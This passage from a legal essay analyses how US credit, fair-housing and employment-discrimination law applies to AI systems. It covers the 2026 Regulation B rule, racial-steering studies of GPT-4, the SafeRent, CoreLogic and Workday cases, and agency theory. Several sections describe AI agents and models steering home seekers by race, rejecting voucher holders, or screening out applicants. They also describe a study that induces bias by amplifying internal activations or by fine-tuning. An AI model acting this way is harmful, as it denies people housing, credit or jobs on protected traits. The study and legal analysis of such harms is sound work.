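These gaps are a poor estimate of what borrowers face today. The models were small, and Agarwal and colleagues gave most of them prompts in a format they had not been trained on. The applications also omitted credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. A lender using a current model with complete files might see much smaller gaps, or none.

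*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Bank of England researchers, compared 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. These applications did include credit scores. The main model, Gemma-3-12B, approved both groups at about the same rate, but its internal activity differed between them. When the researchers amplified that difference at certain layers, nearly all the decisions they tested in one direction flipped. Altered prompts and a small amount of extra training could also make the model biased. The researchers checked their main findings on other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gaps in the other study.

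The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results diverged. The practical lesson for a lender is to test its own model on its own files, and again after any change to the prompt or the training.

The inputs Agarwal and colleagues gave the models also matter legally. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may not discriminate because of the race of other residents of the home's neighbourhood. A lender that gave its model the neighbourhood's minority share, and let this affect decisions, could face a disparate treatment claim. That claim would be harder to bring if the model had picked up the same information from neutral data. Such cases have traditionally been treated as disparate impact. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies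 in this way.

### The rule of April 2026

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, under the name "effects test". On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the test and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. The bureau received about 64,500 public comments, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), and acknowledged that most commenters opposed the change. Neutral criteria now violate Regulation B only if someone intentionally designed or applied them as proxies for a protected trait. A lender that didn't know why its model refused more people from Hispanic neighbourhoods has a defence that it lacked before the rule took effect.

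Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains the bureau's reasons for narrowing disparate impact liability. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits and, in the bureau's view, does not mention effects. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports, which the bureau thinks cannot make up for the missing text. The bureau also worried that liability for unequal outcomes could push lenders to consider race, contrary to constitutional equal protection.

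The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the Act's wording matches language the Supreme Court was interpreting in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case. A Senate report shows that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, and Congress later amended the Act several times without changing the effects test. The history favors the critics, but the bureau's textual argument is serious. When the Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", which has no equivalent in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

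The rule also narrowed the ban on discouragement. Previously, creditors could not make statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying, and the commentary extended this to acts and practices. The ban now covers only words or images directed at applicants or prospective applicants, and only if the creditor knows or has reason to know that they would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. An assistant that shows a good loan to some users and never mentions it to others has made no statement about it to the second group. Regulation B prohibits referrers only from discriminating and discouraging, so the rule narrowed both of their duties.

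The bureau's new commentary adds that the regulation's protections generally apply only to people who have requested or received credit. This is hard to reconcile with a duty on referrers, who often deal with people before they apply. It also conflicts with a 2024 decision of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, which held that the Act itself prohibits discouraging prospective applicants.

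The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule on 27 May by filing its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) in federal court in Washington. The community group Rise Economy and the firms BLDS and SolasAI joined the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending, so lenders must follow it for now. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The blog predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

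Private plaintiffs can still argue that the Act allows disparate impact claims, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. They can also use the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the credit discrimination laws of several states. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. A New York mortgage lender whose model produced the same gap as Llama-3.1-8B could face claims under both the Fair Housing Act and New York law, whatever happens to Regulation B.

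## Housing: advertising, steering and tenant screening by an agent

The Fair Housing Act, under which that New York lender could still face a claim, applies to more people than the credit statute does. Most of it prohibits certain acts, such as refusing to rent someone a home because of their religion, without specifying who might commit them.

Courts have read this wording broadly. In the CoreLogic appeal, the Second Circuit cited decisions in which courts applied the Act, or said it could apply, to home insurers, a bank, a municipality and a real estate agent accused of racial steering. A developer that isn't a landlord can therefore still be liable unless it shows that it didn't do the prohibited act or that its part in the harm was too remote.

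The provision on housing finance is narrower. It applies to people and companies whose business includes making or buying certain loans, or selling, brokering or appraising homes. The loans must be secured on a home, as a mortgage is, or pay for buying, building, improving, repairing or maintaining one. The deposit loans in the property manager example probably don't qualify, because a deposit pays for none of those things, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act matters more for the lender. If the manager's agent offered the loan only to some accepted tenants because of a protected trait, the manager could be offering the others worse rental terms, which a separate provision prohibits.

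Two exemptions protect small owners. One covers buildings with up to four homes where the owner lives in one of them. The other covers some owners of up to three single-family houses, but only if they rent or sell without using a broker or anyone in the business of renting homes. An owner who uses a leasing company's AI agent to find a tenant could lose the second exemption. Neither exemption allows discriminatory advertising.

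### Refusals and advertisements

The Fair Housing Act prohibits using a protected trait as a reason to refuse someone a home, offer them worse terms or falsely tell them that a home is unavailable. An agent that answers enquiries for a landlord can do any of these in a single message. If it tells a mother of three that an apartment is taken and then offers a childless couple a viewing of it, it may have violated the Act before anyone at the leasing office reads the messages.

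The ban on discriminatory statements is easier to break, because a complainant needn't prove a discriminatory motive. Courts ask whether an ordinary reader would take the notice or advertisement to indicate a preference. "No children" plainly indicates one, and "ideal for a young professional couple" might. A language model can pick up such phrases from old listings in its training data, so a landlord should check any advertisement the model writes before publishing it.

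The ban applies to whoever makes, prints or publishes the statement. In 1991 the Second Circuit let a claim proceed against the *New York Times* over years of property advertisements in which nearly all the people pictured were white. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives websites a defence that print newspapers lack, by protecting online services from liability for content that other people supply. In 2008 it protected Craigslist from a suit over its users' housing advertisements. The same year, the Ninth Circuit denied Roommates.com that protection for a questionnaire that made users state their sex and whether they had children, because the company had written the questions. A listing that a developer's model writes from a landlord's short prompt seems closer to the questionnaire than to the Craigslist advertisements, though the landlord supplies part of the content.

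Choosing who sees an advertisement can also be discriminatory. In 2022 the Justice Department alleged that Meta's advertising tools let landlords pick audiences using protected traits, and that its delivery algorithm also relied on those traits. Meta settled for $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build a system to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it. An agent that buys advertising for a landlord and seeks the cheapest clicks could produce a similar gap without any instruction about race.

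The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which administers the Act, issued guidance on digital advertising in April 2024 but has since withdrawn it along with seven other documents, according to its *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (2026). The same notice states that conduct contrary to the Act's text is still open to enforcement, even if it followed the old guidance.

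### Steering home seekers

Steering means guiding people towards or away from an area or building because of a protected trait, either their own or that of the people who live there. Examples in HUD's regulations include exaggerating a neighbourhood's drawbacks, failing to mention its attractions, and telling someone that they wouldn't be comfortable with the neighbours. The home seeker may get a good apartment and never learn what the agent left out.

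Fair housing groups look for steering with paired tests, in which two people of different races with similar finances make the same enquiry. *Long Island Divided* (2019), by the newspaper *Newsday*, reports on 86 such tests of human real estate agents. It found evidence of unequal treatment in 49 percent of tests with Black testers, 39 percent with Hispanic testers and 19 percent with Asian testers.

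In *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues asked GPT-4 to recommend neighbourhoods in ten large majority-minority US cities, varying the home seeker's stated race and other details. The recommendations changed with race, most clearly in cities such as New York and Chicago. Home seekers who gave no race tended to get recommendations similar to those for white home seekers. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is better evidence that steering can happen than of how often current assistants do it.

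A company can run this test on its own assistant. Suppose it sends 500 requests in which the user mentions being white and 500 otherwise identical requests in which the user mentions being Black. If one suburb appears in 300 of the first set of answers (60 percent) and 180 of the second (36 percent), the company would find it hard to argue that the gap came from budget or commuting time, because only race varied.

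Someone who asks an assistant for an apartment near a particular mosque is making their own choice, and the Act doesn't restrict where people choose to look. The risk of steering is greater when a user asks for "a safe area with good schools", because the assistant has to decide which places fit. If it takes the user's surname into account, the company behind it may have steered that user.

### When an assistant needs a real estate licence

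State licensing laws cover work done for someone else for pay, so renters don't need a licence to look for their own homes, even if they use software. The company behind the assistant might need one, though. Texas defines a broker to include anyone who, for pay, helps another person locate a property to buy or lease. New York's definition includes negotiating a rental for another person for a fee. California separately licenses businesses that charge prospective tenants in advance for rental listings.

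A developer that charges a general subscription can argue that users aren't paying it to find homes. That argument is weaker if a landlord pays for each tenant the assistant finds, or if the assistant negotiates the rent. Passing enquiries to a licensed brokerage avoids most of the licensing problem, provided the brokerage itself does the licensed work.

### A chatbot and housing vouchers

Housing vouchers are public subsidies that pay part of a low-income tenant's rent. Federal law generally doesn't stop private landlords from refusing them, but many state and city laws do. Illinois has prohibited discrimination over a tenant's lawful source of income since January 2023.

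Later that year, the Illinois fair housing group Open Communities sued Harbor Group Management, a property manager, and PERQ, which supplied its leasing chatbot. According to the complaint, the chatbot told voucher holders that the company didn't accept vouchers. Open Communities relied on the Illinois rule and argued that the refusals had a disparate impact on Black renters under the Fair Housing Act, because Black households were overrepresented among voucher holders. The parties settled in early 2024, so no court ruled on PERQ's liability.

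A human receptionist following the same script would have committed the same alleged violation, though probably more slowly and not in every case. A manager with buildings in several states needs to give its agent each state's voucher rules and check what the agent tells people.

An organisation might now struggle to bring such a suit. In the CoreLogic appeal, the Second Circuit dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center's part of the case because the centre had no injury of its own. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, spending money to investigate a company and campaign against it doesn't count as such an injury. The Second Circuit contrasted the centre with the housing group in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which ran a counselling and referral service that a landlord's false information had directly impaired. A group that helps people find apartments would have a better argument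 if its staff wasted time on a chatbot's false answers.

### SafeRent and CoreLogic

The two leading tenant-screening cases concern different products from the same company. SafeRent Solutions was formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, according to Greater Boston Legal Services (GBLS, 2024), which represented tenants against it.

Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in Massachusetts in 2021, and the landlord turned her down because of her SafeRent Score. Her lawyers at Cohen Milstein argue that the algorithm ignored the most relevant fact about applicants like her, which is that public housing authorities pay on average over 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. Landlords couldn't adjust the score or add weight for a voucher.

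SafeRent asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that landlords made the final decision. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, Louis's lawyers and the Justice Department replied that the algorithm still affected access to housing. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley allowed the discrimination claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling established only that a screening company could be liable if the plaintiffs proved them.

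The parties then settled for $2.275 million. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) defines two groups of beneficiaries, both made up of voucher users whom landlords in Massachusetts had refused because of their SafeRent Score. One group includes people of any race, and the other includes only Black and Hispanic people but covers a period that starts a year earlier. SafeRent admitted no fault and, according to Fortune (2024), still maintained that its scores were lawful.

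The settlement's changes to SafeRent's product may matter more than the money. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores for voucher holders, or accept-or-decline recommendations based on those scores. Customers who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't currently have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). If SafeRent develops a new score for voucher holders, an outside expert acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate it. A landlord whose agent orders the reports therefore has to make sure the agent has each applicant's voucher status before it requests a score.

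CoreLogic's criminal records product left more to the landlord, which decided the case. The Second Circuit applied a rule from *Bank of America v. Miami*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision, that a defendant is liable only for harm at the first step after its own conduct. Foreseeing the harm isn't enough. Because the landlord made decisions between CoreLogic's tool and the refusal, the refusal was beyond that first step. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed under the Biden administration, had supported the tenants.

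Carmen Arroyo, the mother in the case, also relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which an employer can be liable for a supervisor's bias if the supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to fire someone. The Second Circuit said the theory applies when the decision-maker acts as a mere conduit for someone else's discrimination, but it found that the landlord had applied its own policies. The court decided the appeal in CoreLogic's favour in February 2026, and no petition to the Supreme Court appears to have followed.

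A general-purpose agent could resemble either product. If a landlord tells it to flag evictions in the past three years, and a person reads what it finds, its supplier is in much the same position as CoreLogic. If the landlord asks only for the best tenants, the agent has to set the criteria itself and may recommend whom to refuse. The supplier would then look more like SafeRent, and a landlord who approved every recommendation unread would look rather like a conduit. Tenant files can also count as consumer reports, which brings separate duties.

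### Landlords' liability for other people

In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the Fair Housing Act follows the ordinary rules of vicarious liability. An employer or principal is liable for discrimination by its employees and legal agents within the scope of their work, even if it was not itself at fault. The Holleys, an interracial couple, had tried to buy a house in California through a real estate company called Triad. They said that a Triad salesman blocked the purchase because of their race, and they sued both the company and David Meyer, its president and owner. The salesman's employer was the company, so Meyer wasn't liable merely because he owned and ran it.

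A landlord can therefore be liable for a leasing company's discrimination even if the landlord neither ordered it nor knew about it. HUD took the same view of outsourced screening in 2024, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Issues Guidance on Applicability of the Fair Housing Act* (2024). The landlord remains responsible for its own decisions and may be vicariously liable for the screening company's conduct.

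A landlord's liability is more direct when the agent is software. An AI agent can't be an agent in the legal sense, so it has no liability of its own to pass to the landlord. If it sends a discriminatory refusal from the landlord's account, the natural reading is that the landlord sent it. A landlord who says the software acted alone hasn't identified any other person who acted.

Intent is harder to establish when an AI agent, unprompted, turns a tenant away because of race. The law attributes a salesman's motive to the company he works for, but with an agent there may be no human motive to attribute. The tenant can still argue that the landlord adopted a process that used race, which is disparate treatment regardless of anyone's motive. If the agent relied on neutral facts that correlate with race, the tenant will usually need to bring a disparate impact claim.

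### Disparate impact since 2025

The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). The plaintiff alleged that a Texas agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The Court also said that a statistical gap alone isn't enough, and that the plaintiff has to identify a policy that caused it.

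Federal appeals courts disagree about how demanding this is. The Fifth Circuit reads the decision as stricter than HUD's regulation, while the Second Circuit reads it as creating no new rule. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a Second Circuit ruling in a mortgage discrimination case that raised the issue, according to Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026).

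Under HUD's regulation, the tenant must first show that a practice causes, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The landlord must then show that the practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate interest, such as collecting the rent. The tenant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. This last step is easier to test with software, because a tenant's expert can rerun an agent on the same applications with one criterion removed and see whether it still predicts unpaid rent as well.

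HUD (2026) proposed on 14 January to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the question to the courts. HUD adopted the regulation in 2013, replaced it in 2020 with a version that a Massachusetts court blocked, and restored the original in 2023. It now argues that judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute and that the regulation has fallen behind the case law. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed removing disparate impact from its separate rules for recipients of federal housing money, and the comment period closed on 9 October. Neither proposal appears to be final.

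Deleting the rule would matter less for housing than the equivalent change to Regulation B did for lenders, because the Supreme Court has settled the question and HUD can't reverse its decision. HUD says that its proposal doesn't affect anyone's rights or obligations. But tenants would lose an established set of steps, and courts in different regions could differ more in their rulings.

HUD has already changed its enforcement under a memo of 16 September 2025. Its staff don't use disparate impact and prioritize strong evidence of intentional discrimination, according to the National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents*. Political appointees must approve a detailed memo before staff bring a charge. HUD has also withdrawn its 2016 guidance on criminal records, one of 13 documents listed in *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional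 Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026).

HUD's (2024) tenant-screening guidance, issued the same day as its advertising guidance, is on neither withdrawal list. Its advice is still sensible, particularly the recommendation to screen only for information relevant to whether someone will keep to the lease. But a landlord shouldn't expect HUD to enforce the parts that depend on disparate impact.

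Private plaintiffs and states can still enforce fair housing law. A tenant has two years to sue, whatever HUD decides about a complaint. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026). A landlord whose agent rejects voucher holders in Illinois or Massachusetts faces more legal risk from a state official or a class action than from HUD.

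## Employment: whether the supplier of a hiring agent can be sued

In the same week that it screened tenants, the property manager's agent sorted 120 job applicants and left 84 of them off its shortlist. Those 84 people have fewer parties they could sue than the rejected tenants do, because the Fair Housing Act applies to almost anyone who does what it prohibits, whereas the employment discrimination statutes apply only to listed kinds of party. A supplier of hiring software isn't clearly one of them.

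### Employers, employment agencies and unions

Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of a business that had enough staff to be covered in at least 20 weeks of the current or previous year. The disability and age statutes also include employers' agents. A rejected applicant can therefore argue that a software company is itself an employer because it acts as an employer's legal agent. But a supplier that screens applicants only for shops with nine staff has no duties under these statutes, because it isn't the legal agent of anyone they cover.

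Title VII applies to employment agencies whether or not anyone pays them, and it bars them from refusing to refer people for work because of a protected trait. The age statute doesn't cover agencies that only look for jobs on workers' behalf. An assistant that served only job seekers could therefore be covered as an employment agency under Title VII if it hid some vacancies from women, but probably not under the age statute if it hid them from people over 50.

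Title VII covers a labor organization, in practice a union, if it runs a hiring hall or has at least 15 members. A covered union may not exclude people from membership, or refuse to refer them for work, because of a protected trait. A union that let an AI agent choose which members to send to a building site would itself have to follow these rules. The definition also includes a union's agents in the legal sense, but the main lawsuit over hiring software concerns employers.

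### Mobley's claim against Workday

Workday sells personnel software, including a platform on which employers receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it from 2017 and got none. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract job he was already doing there. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

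Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Mobley's amended complaint in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). As in the SafeRent case, the judge had to take the allegations as true at this stage. Workday argued that it only provided a tool that applied employers' own criteria, according to a summary by the law firm Seyfarth. Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' legal agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. She read the complaint as alleging that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

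Federal appeals courts elsewhere had already held outside companies liable on this basis. In 1982 the Second Circuit applied Title VII to a benefits administrator whose mortality tables gave men higher retirement payments than women. Lin noted that the court considered which task the employer had handed over, not whether people or machines did the calculations. She reasoned that if the law treated software differently, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less.

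Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs a tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, then sells it to employers who don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without liability for legal agents, nobody would be liable for that scheme.

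She drew a limit with two examples. An employer might use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and then reject everyone over forty, or it might send rejections by email. The makers of the spreadsheet and email software take no part in deciding whom to hire, so they aren't legal agents.

Lin rejected Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, and she didn't let him try again. Agencies find candidates for employers, but Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday became involved only when he applied. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerges. His disparate impact claims survived. Lin thought that 100 rejections by employers that shared one screening supplier were comparable to one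 employer turning down 100 qualified applicants like him.

### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a collective. Members of a collective must opt in, while a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the judge first certifies a collective provisionally, so that other applicants can learn of the case. After both sides have gathered evidence, the defendant typically asks for decertification, and the judge then examines much more closely whether the members' claims belong together. Mobley therefore had to meet only a "low bar" at the first step, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). He met it by alleging one policy common to all members, the use of Workday's recommendation system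 to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

Workday disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), a September essay in *Stanford Law Review Online*. This could be the largest collective any court has certified, though the figure is for applications, not people, and Mobley alone submitted more than 100. Workday suggested that hundreds of millions of people might qualify. Judge Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", HR Dive reports.

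In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch searches past applicants for people who might suit a new one. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology, but the judge focused on what the features did for the employer. She allowed Workday to exclude customers that received no scores or never used them to screen anyone.

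### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have both taken that view, holding that the relevant clause protects only people who already have the job. HR Dive reports that Lin disagreed on 6 March. A 2017 decision of her own court had allowed such claims, and she held that it hadn't depended on deference to a regulator. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing (2026), an employment lawyer, writes that Workday's arguments were weak, that the ruling changed little, and that the company was probably trying to narrow the case before settling it.

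Disparate impact is the only age claim left in the case, so the whole collective would lose its claim if a higher court sided with the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits. Workday asked for permission to appeal this question immediately. Lin refused in early July because an appeal wouldn't "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

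On 29 May a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, decided what evidence Workday had to hand over. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that Workday could withhold the results of its own bias tests because its lawyers had selected the test data, the tests were done for legal advice, and the company hadn't given the results to a regulator. Workday didn't waive this privilege by publishing a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to demand that data from them. Some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She ordered Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce, because it uses the same tools for its own hiring.

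On 22 June, Lin let applicants who lived and applied for jobs outside California pursue claims against Workday under the state's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs, runs and controls its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday's liability under that law doesn't depend on its customers' liability. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, it is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. An Ohio applicant rejected by a Texas company may therefore have a California claim against Workday, although the ruling doesn't bring the Texas company under California law.

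The same ruling let one plaintiff continue with a disability claim. She has asthma and is a cancer survivor, and she alleges that the tools detect signs of illness such as medical leave and gaps in employment. Bussing had doubted in the spring that software could yet infer cancer from a job application, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that it did.

The plaintiffs have since asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000. The plaintiffs' declarations describe rejection or silence from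 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

That comparison is a problem for the plaintiffs, since fewer than one in five of those employers were using the features they blame. But it doesn't show that the features are fair, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Better evidence would compare how often older and younger applicants got through with a feature on and with it off. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't record it. The plaintiffs also can't see Workday's bias tests.

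The hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone or whether Workday was in fact a legal agent of its customers.

### Does the theory depend on the regulator?

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these statutes, supported Mobley in an April 2024 brief. Later that year, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended judges' deference to regulators, and in January 2025 the commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. The legal-agent theory would now be vulnerable if it depended on the commission's view.

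Chang argues that Lin's theory never depended on deference to regulators, because Lin based it on the words "any agent" and on earlier court decisions. Title VII doesn't define "agent", and in *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992), a case about pension law, the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning keeps that meaning in a federal statute. *Loper Bright* requires courts to find a statute's single best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation. Chang counts this presumption among those tools, so he thinks the end of deference strengthens the theory. The Supreme Court has applied agency law to Title VII before, using an earlier edition of the *Restatement* in 1998 to decide when employers are liable for harassment by supervisors.

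This part of his argument is persuasive, but his claim that a federal judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers reached the same idea independently is weaker. California adopted its definition of a legal agent in 2025, after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers had good reason to repeat her wording. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind Lin, hasn't decided the question. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), it held that individual supervisors aren't personally liable as their employer's legal agents, and Workday reads the decision as excluding outside companies too.

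### Who controls the software

The common-law route adds a requirement that Lin didn't apply in her order, where she asked what task the employer had handed over. The *Restatement* requires the principal to have control over its legal agent, and both sides must agree to the arrangement. An employer that signs a contract and uploads its vacancies shows that it wants Workday to act for it, and Workday agrees by doing the work. But the employer can't inspect how the software scores people or supervise it as it runs, so Workday looks more like an independent contractor with its own methods than a legal agent.

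In *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit reasoned partly that employers already control their supervisors, so suing the supervisors as well would add little. Lin distinguished Workday from those supervisors partly because nobody had alleged that its customers controlled it tightly. But that reason for making Workday separately liable is also a reason to doubt that it was a legal agent.

Chang's answer, which he calls "Functional Control Inversion", relies on the difference between having a right of control and using it. Under the *Restatement*'s official comments, a principal who never exercises its right of control still has it, and someone can be a legal agent even though the principal may not direct their professional judgement. A client, for example, can't dictate how a lawyer reads a contract but can give instructions and end the relationship. Employers likewise can reconfigure or switch off Workday's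 features, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or cancel the contract. Chang also cites a Tenth Circuit decision that a "minimal level of control" is enough for agency, and that closer control is required only for employees.

The power to cancel a hiring tool or ignore its output may not be enough to make the supplier a company's legal agent, because a company can do the same with spreadsheet software, and nobody thinks the spreadsheet's maker is its agent. The *Restatement* also calls agency a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. That fits poorly with a company selling the same product to more than 11,500 organisations, many of which compete for the same workers. A judge could accept everything Chang says about *Darden* and still find that ordinary software customers lack the kind of control that agency requires.

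Workday's public defence helps the plaintiff answer the objection that Workday is an independent contractor because its customers lack control. Its spokesperson told HR Dive that customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". But Workday is also denying that customers handed over any decision, so the dispute moves from whether customers had control to whether they delegated decisions to Workday.

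### Taking part or supplying a tool

Chang would decide whether an employer has delegated hiring decisions to a supplier by the software's "decisional weight", meaning how much its output determines who gets through. A company that supplies a searchable database of candidates without scoring or filtering them is only a tool provider. The weight is greatest when software rejects people before anyone at the employer opens their file, as Mobley alleges. His rejection at 1:50 a.m. is useful evidence of this, because few recruiters work at that hour.

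Recommendations that a recruiter reviews fall in between. Chang would treat the supplier as a legal agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, even though they are free to, and as a tool provider if the recommendation is one consideration among several. Applicants could support the claim that the supplier is a legal agent with statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview, or with the supplier's own advertising, such as a promise to cut screening time by a stated percentage.

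Workday says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. CoreLogic won its housing appeal on a similar point, because the landlord had applied its own policies to the screening report. But the Second Circuit ruled after a trial and considered what had caused the landlord's refusal, whereas the judge in *Mobley* considered whether the employer had delegated screening.

Chang's test could defeat Workday's defence for some employers but still damage the plaintiffs' case. If legal agency depends on whether recruiters follow the software's advice, the answer may differ between a retailer that never looks past the top ten applicants and a hospital that reads every application. Workday argues against the proposed classes on this ground, saying a court could judge agency only job by job. Under Lin's wording, the question is whether employers used the system to score, sort,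 rank or screen applicants. This suits a large group better because the question is the same for everyone, and it also covers employers that gave the scores little weight.

### When an employer only writes a prompt

Workday built and sold its features for hiring, but a general-purpose model may have no hiring features until an employer pastes in résumés. Two prompts from the same employer can fall on different sides of Lin's line. If a warehouse asks for every applicant who has a forklift licence and two years' experience, the model applies the employer's criteria much as a spreadsheet would, though it may misread a résumé. If the warehouse asks for the ten best applicants, the model has to work out what "best" means and so takes part in the choice.

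The software can't be the legal agent, however, so the plaintiff still has to show that the employer delegated the choice to the developer. This is hard when the developer sells the same access to everybody and doesn't know that a particular customer is hiring. Chang addresses the situation where an employer downloads an openly released model and runs it on its own computers. The publisher hasn't agreed to do anything for that employer and isn't its legal agent, so the employer answers for the result.

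The closest case Chang discusses for a model that the developer runs is *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit that a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. ChatGPT had made false statements in response to a journalist's question, and the journalist recognised within about an hour and a half that they were untrue. Chang reasons that the journalist remained the decision-maker because he chose the prompt and judged the output, whereas Workday's customers allegedly handed over the decision itself.

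The comparison works less well for an employer that chooses the prompt and then accepts the shortlist unread. By Chang's measure of decisional weight, the model is then doing what Workday's software allegedly does, but the developer hasn't agreed to screen applicants for this employer, so it is probably not the employer's legal agent. The case against the developer would be stronger if it offered a ready-made recruiting function or took on the employer as a recruitment client. A firm that builds a screening product on somebody else's model would be in much the same position as Workday, and the model's developer would be one step further from the employer.

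The employment-agency theory could also return. Lin rejected it because Workday hadn't found any candidates. An agent does find candidates when it searches the web for people who fit a job description, which is one of OpenAI's suggested uses. Workday's Fetch also does so, in a sense, but Mobley wrote the complaint Lin was considering before Workday bought Fetch. The developer could answer that an agency must procure workers "regularly", which courts have read as requiring procurement to be a significant part of its business, and that recruitment is a tiny part of what its customers do with its product. That defence gets weaker as the developer promotes the agent for recruitment.

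Applicants can still sue the employer in the meantime, because it remains liable for disparate impact whether or not it knew what the model was doing. But they lose the option of suing one defendant whose software was used in hundreds of separate refusals.

### How the prompt changes the result

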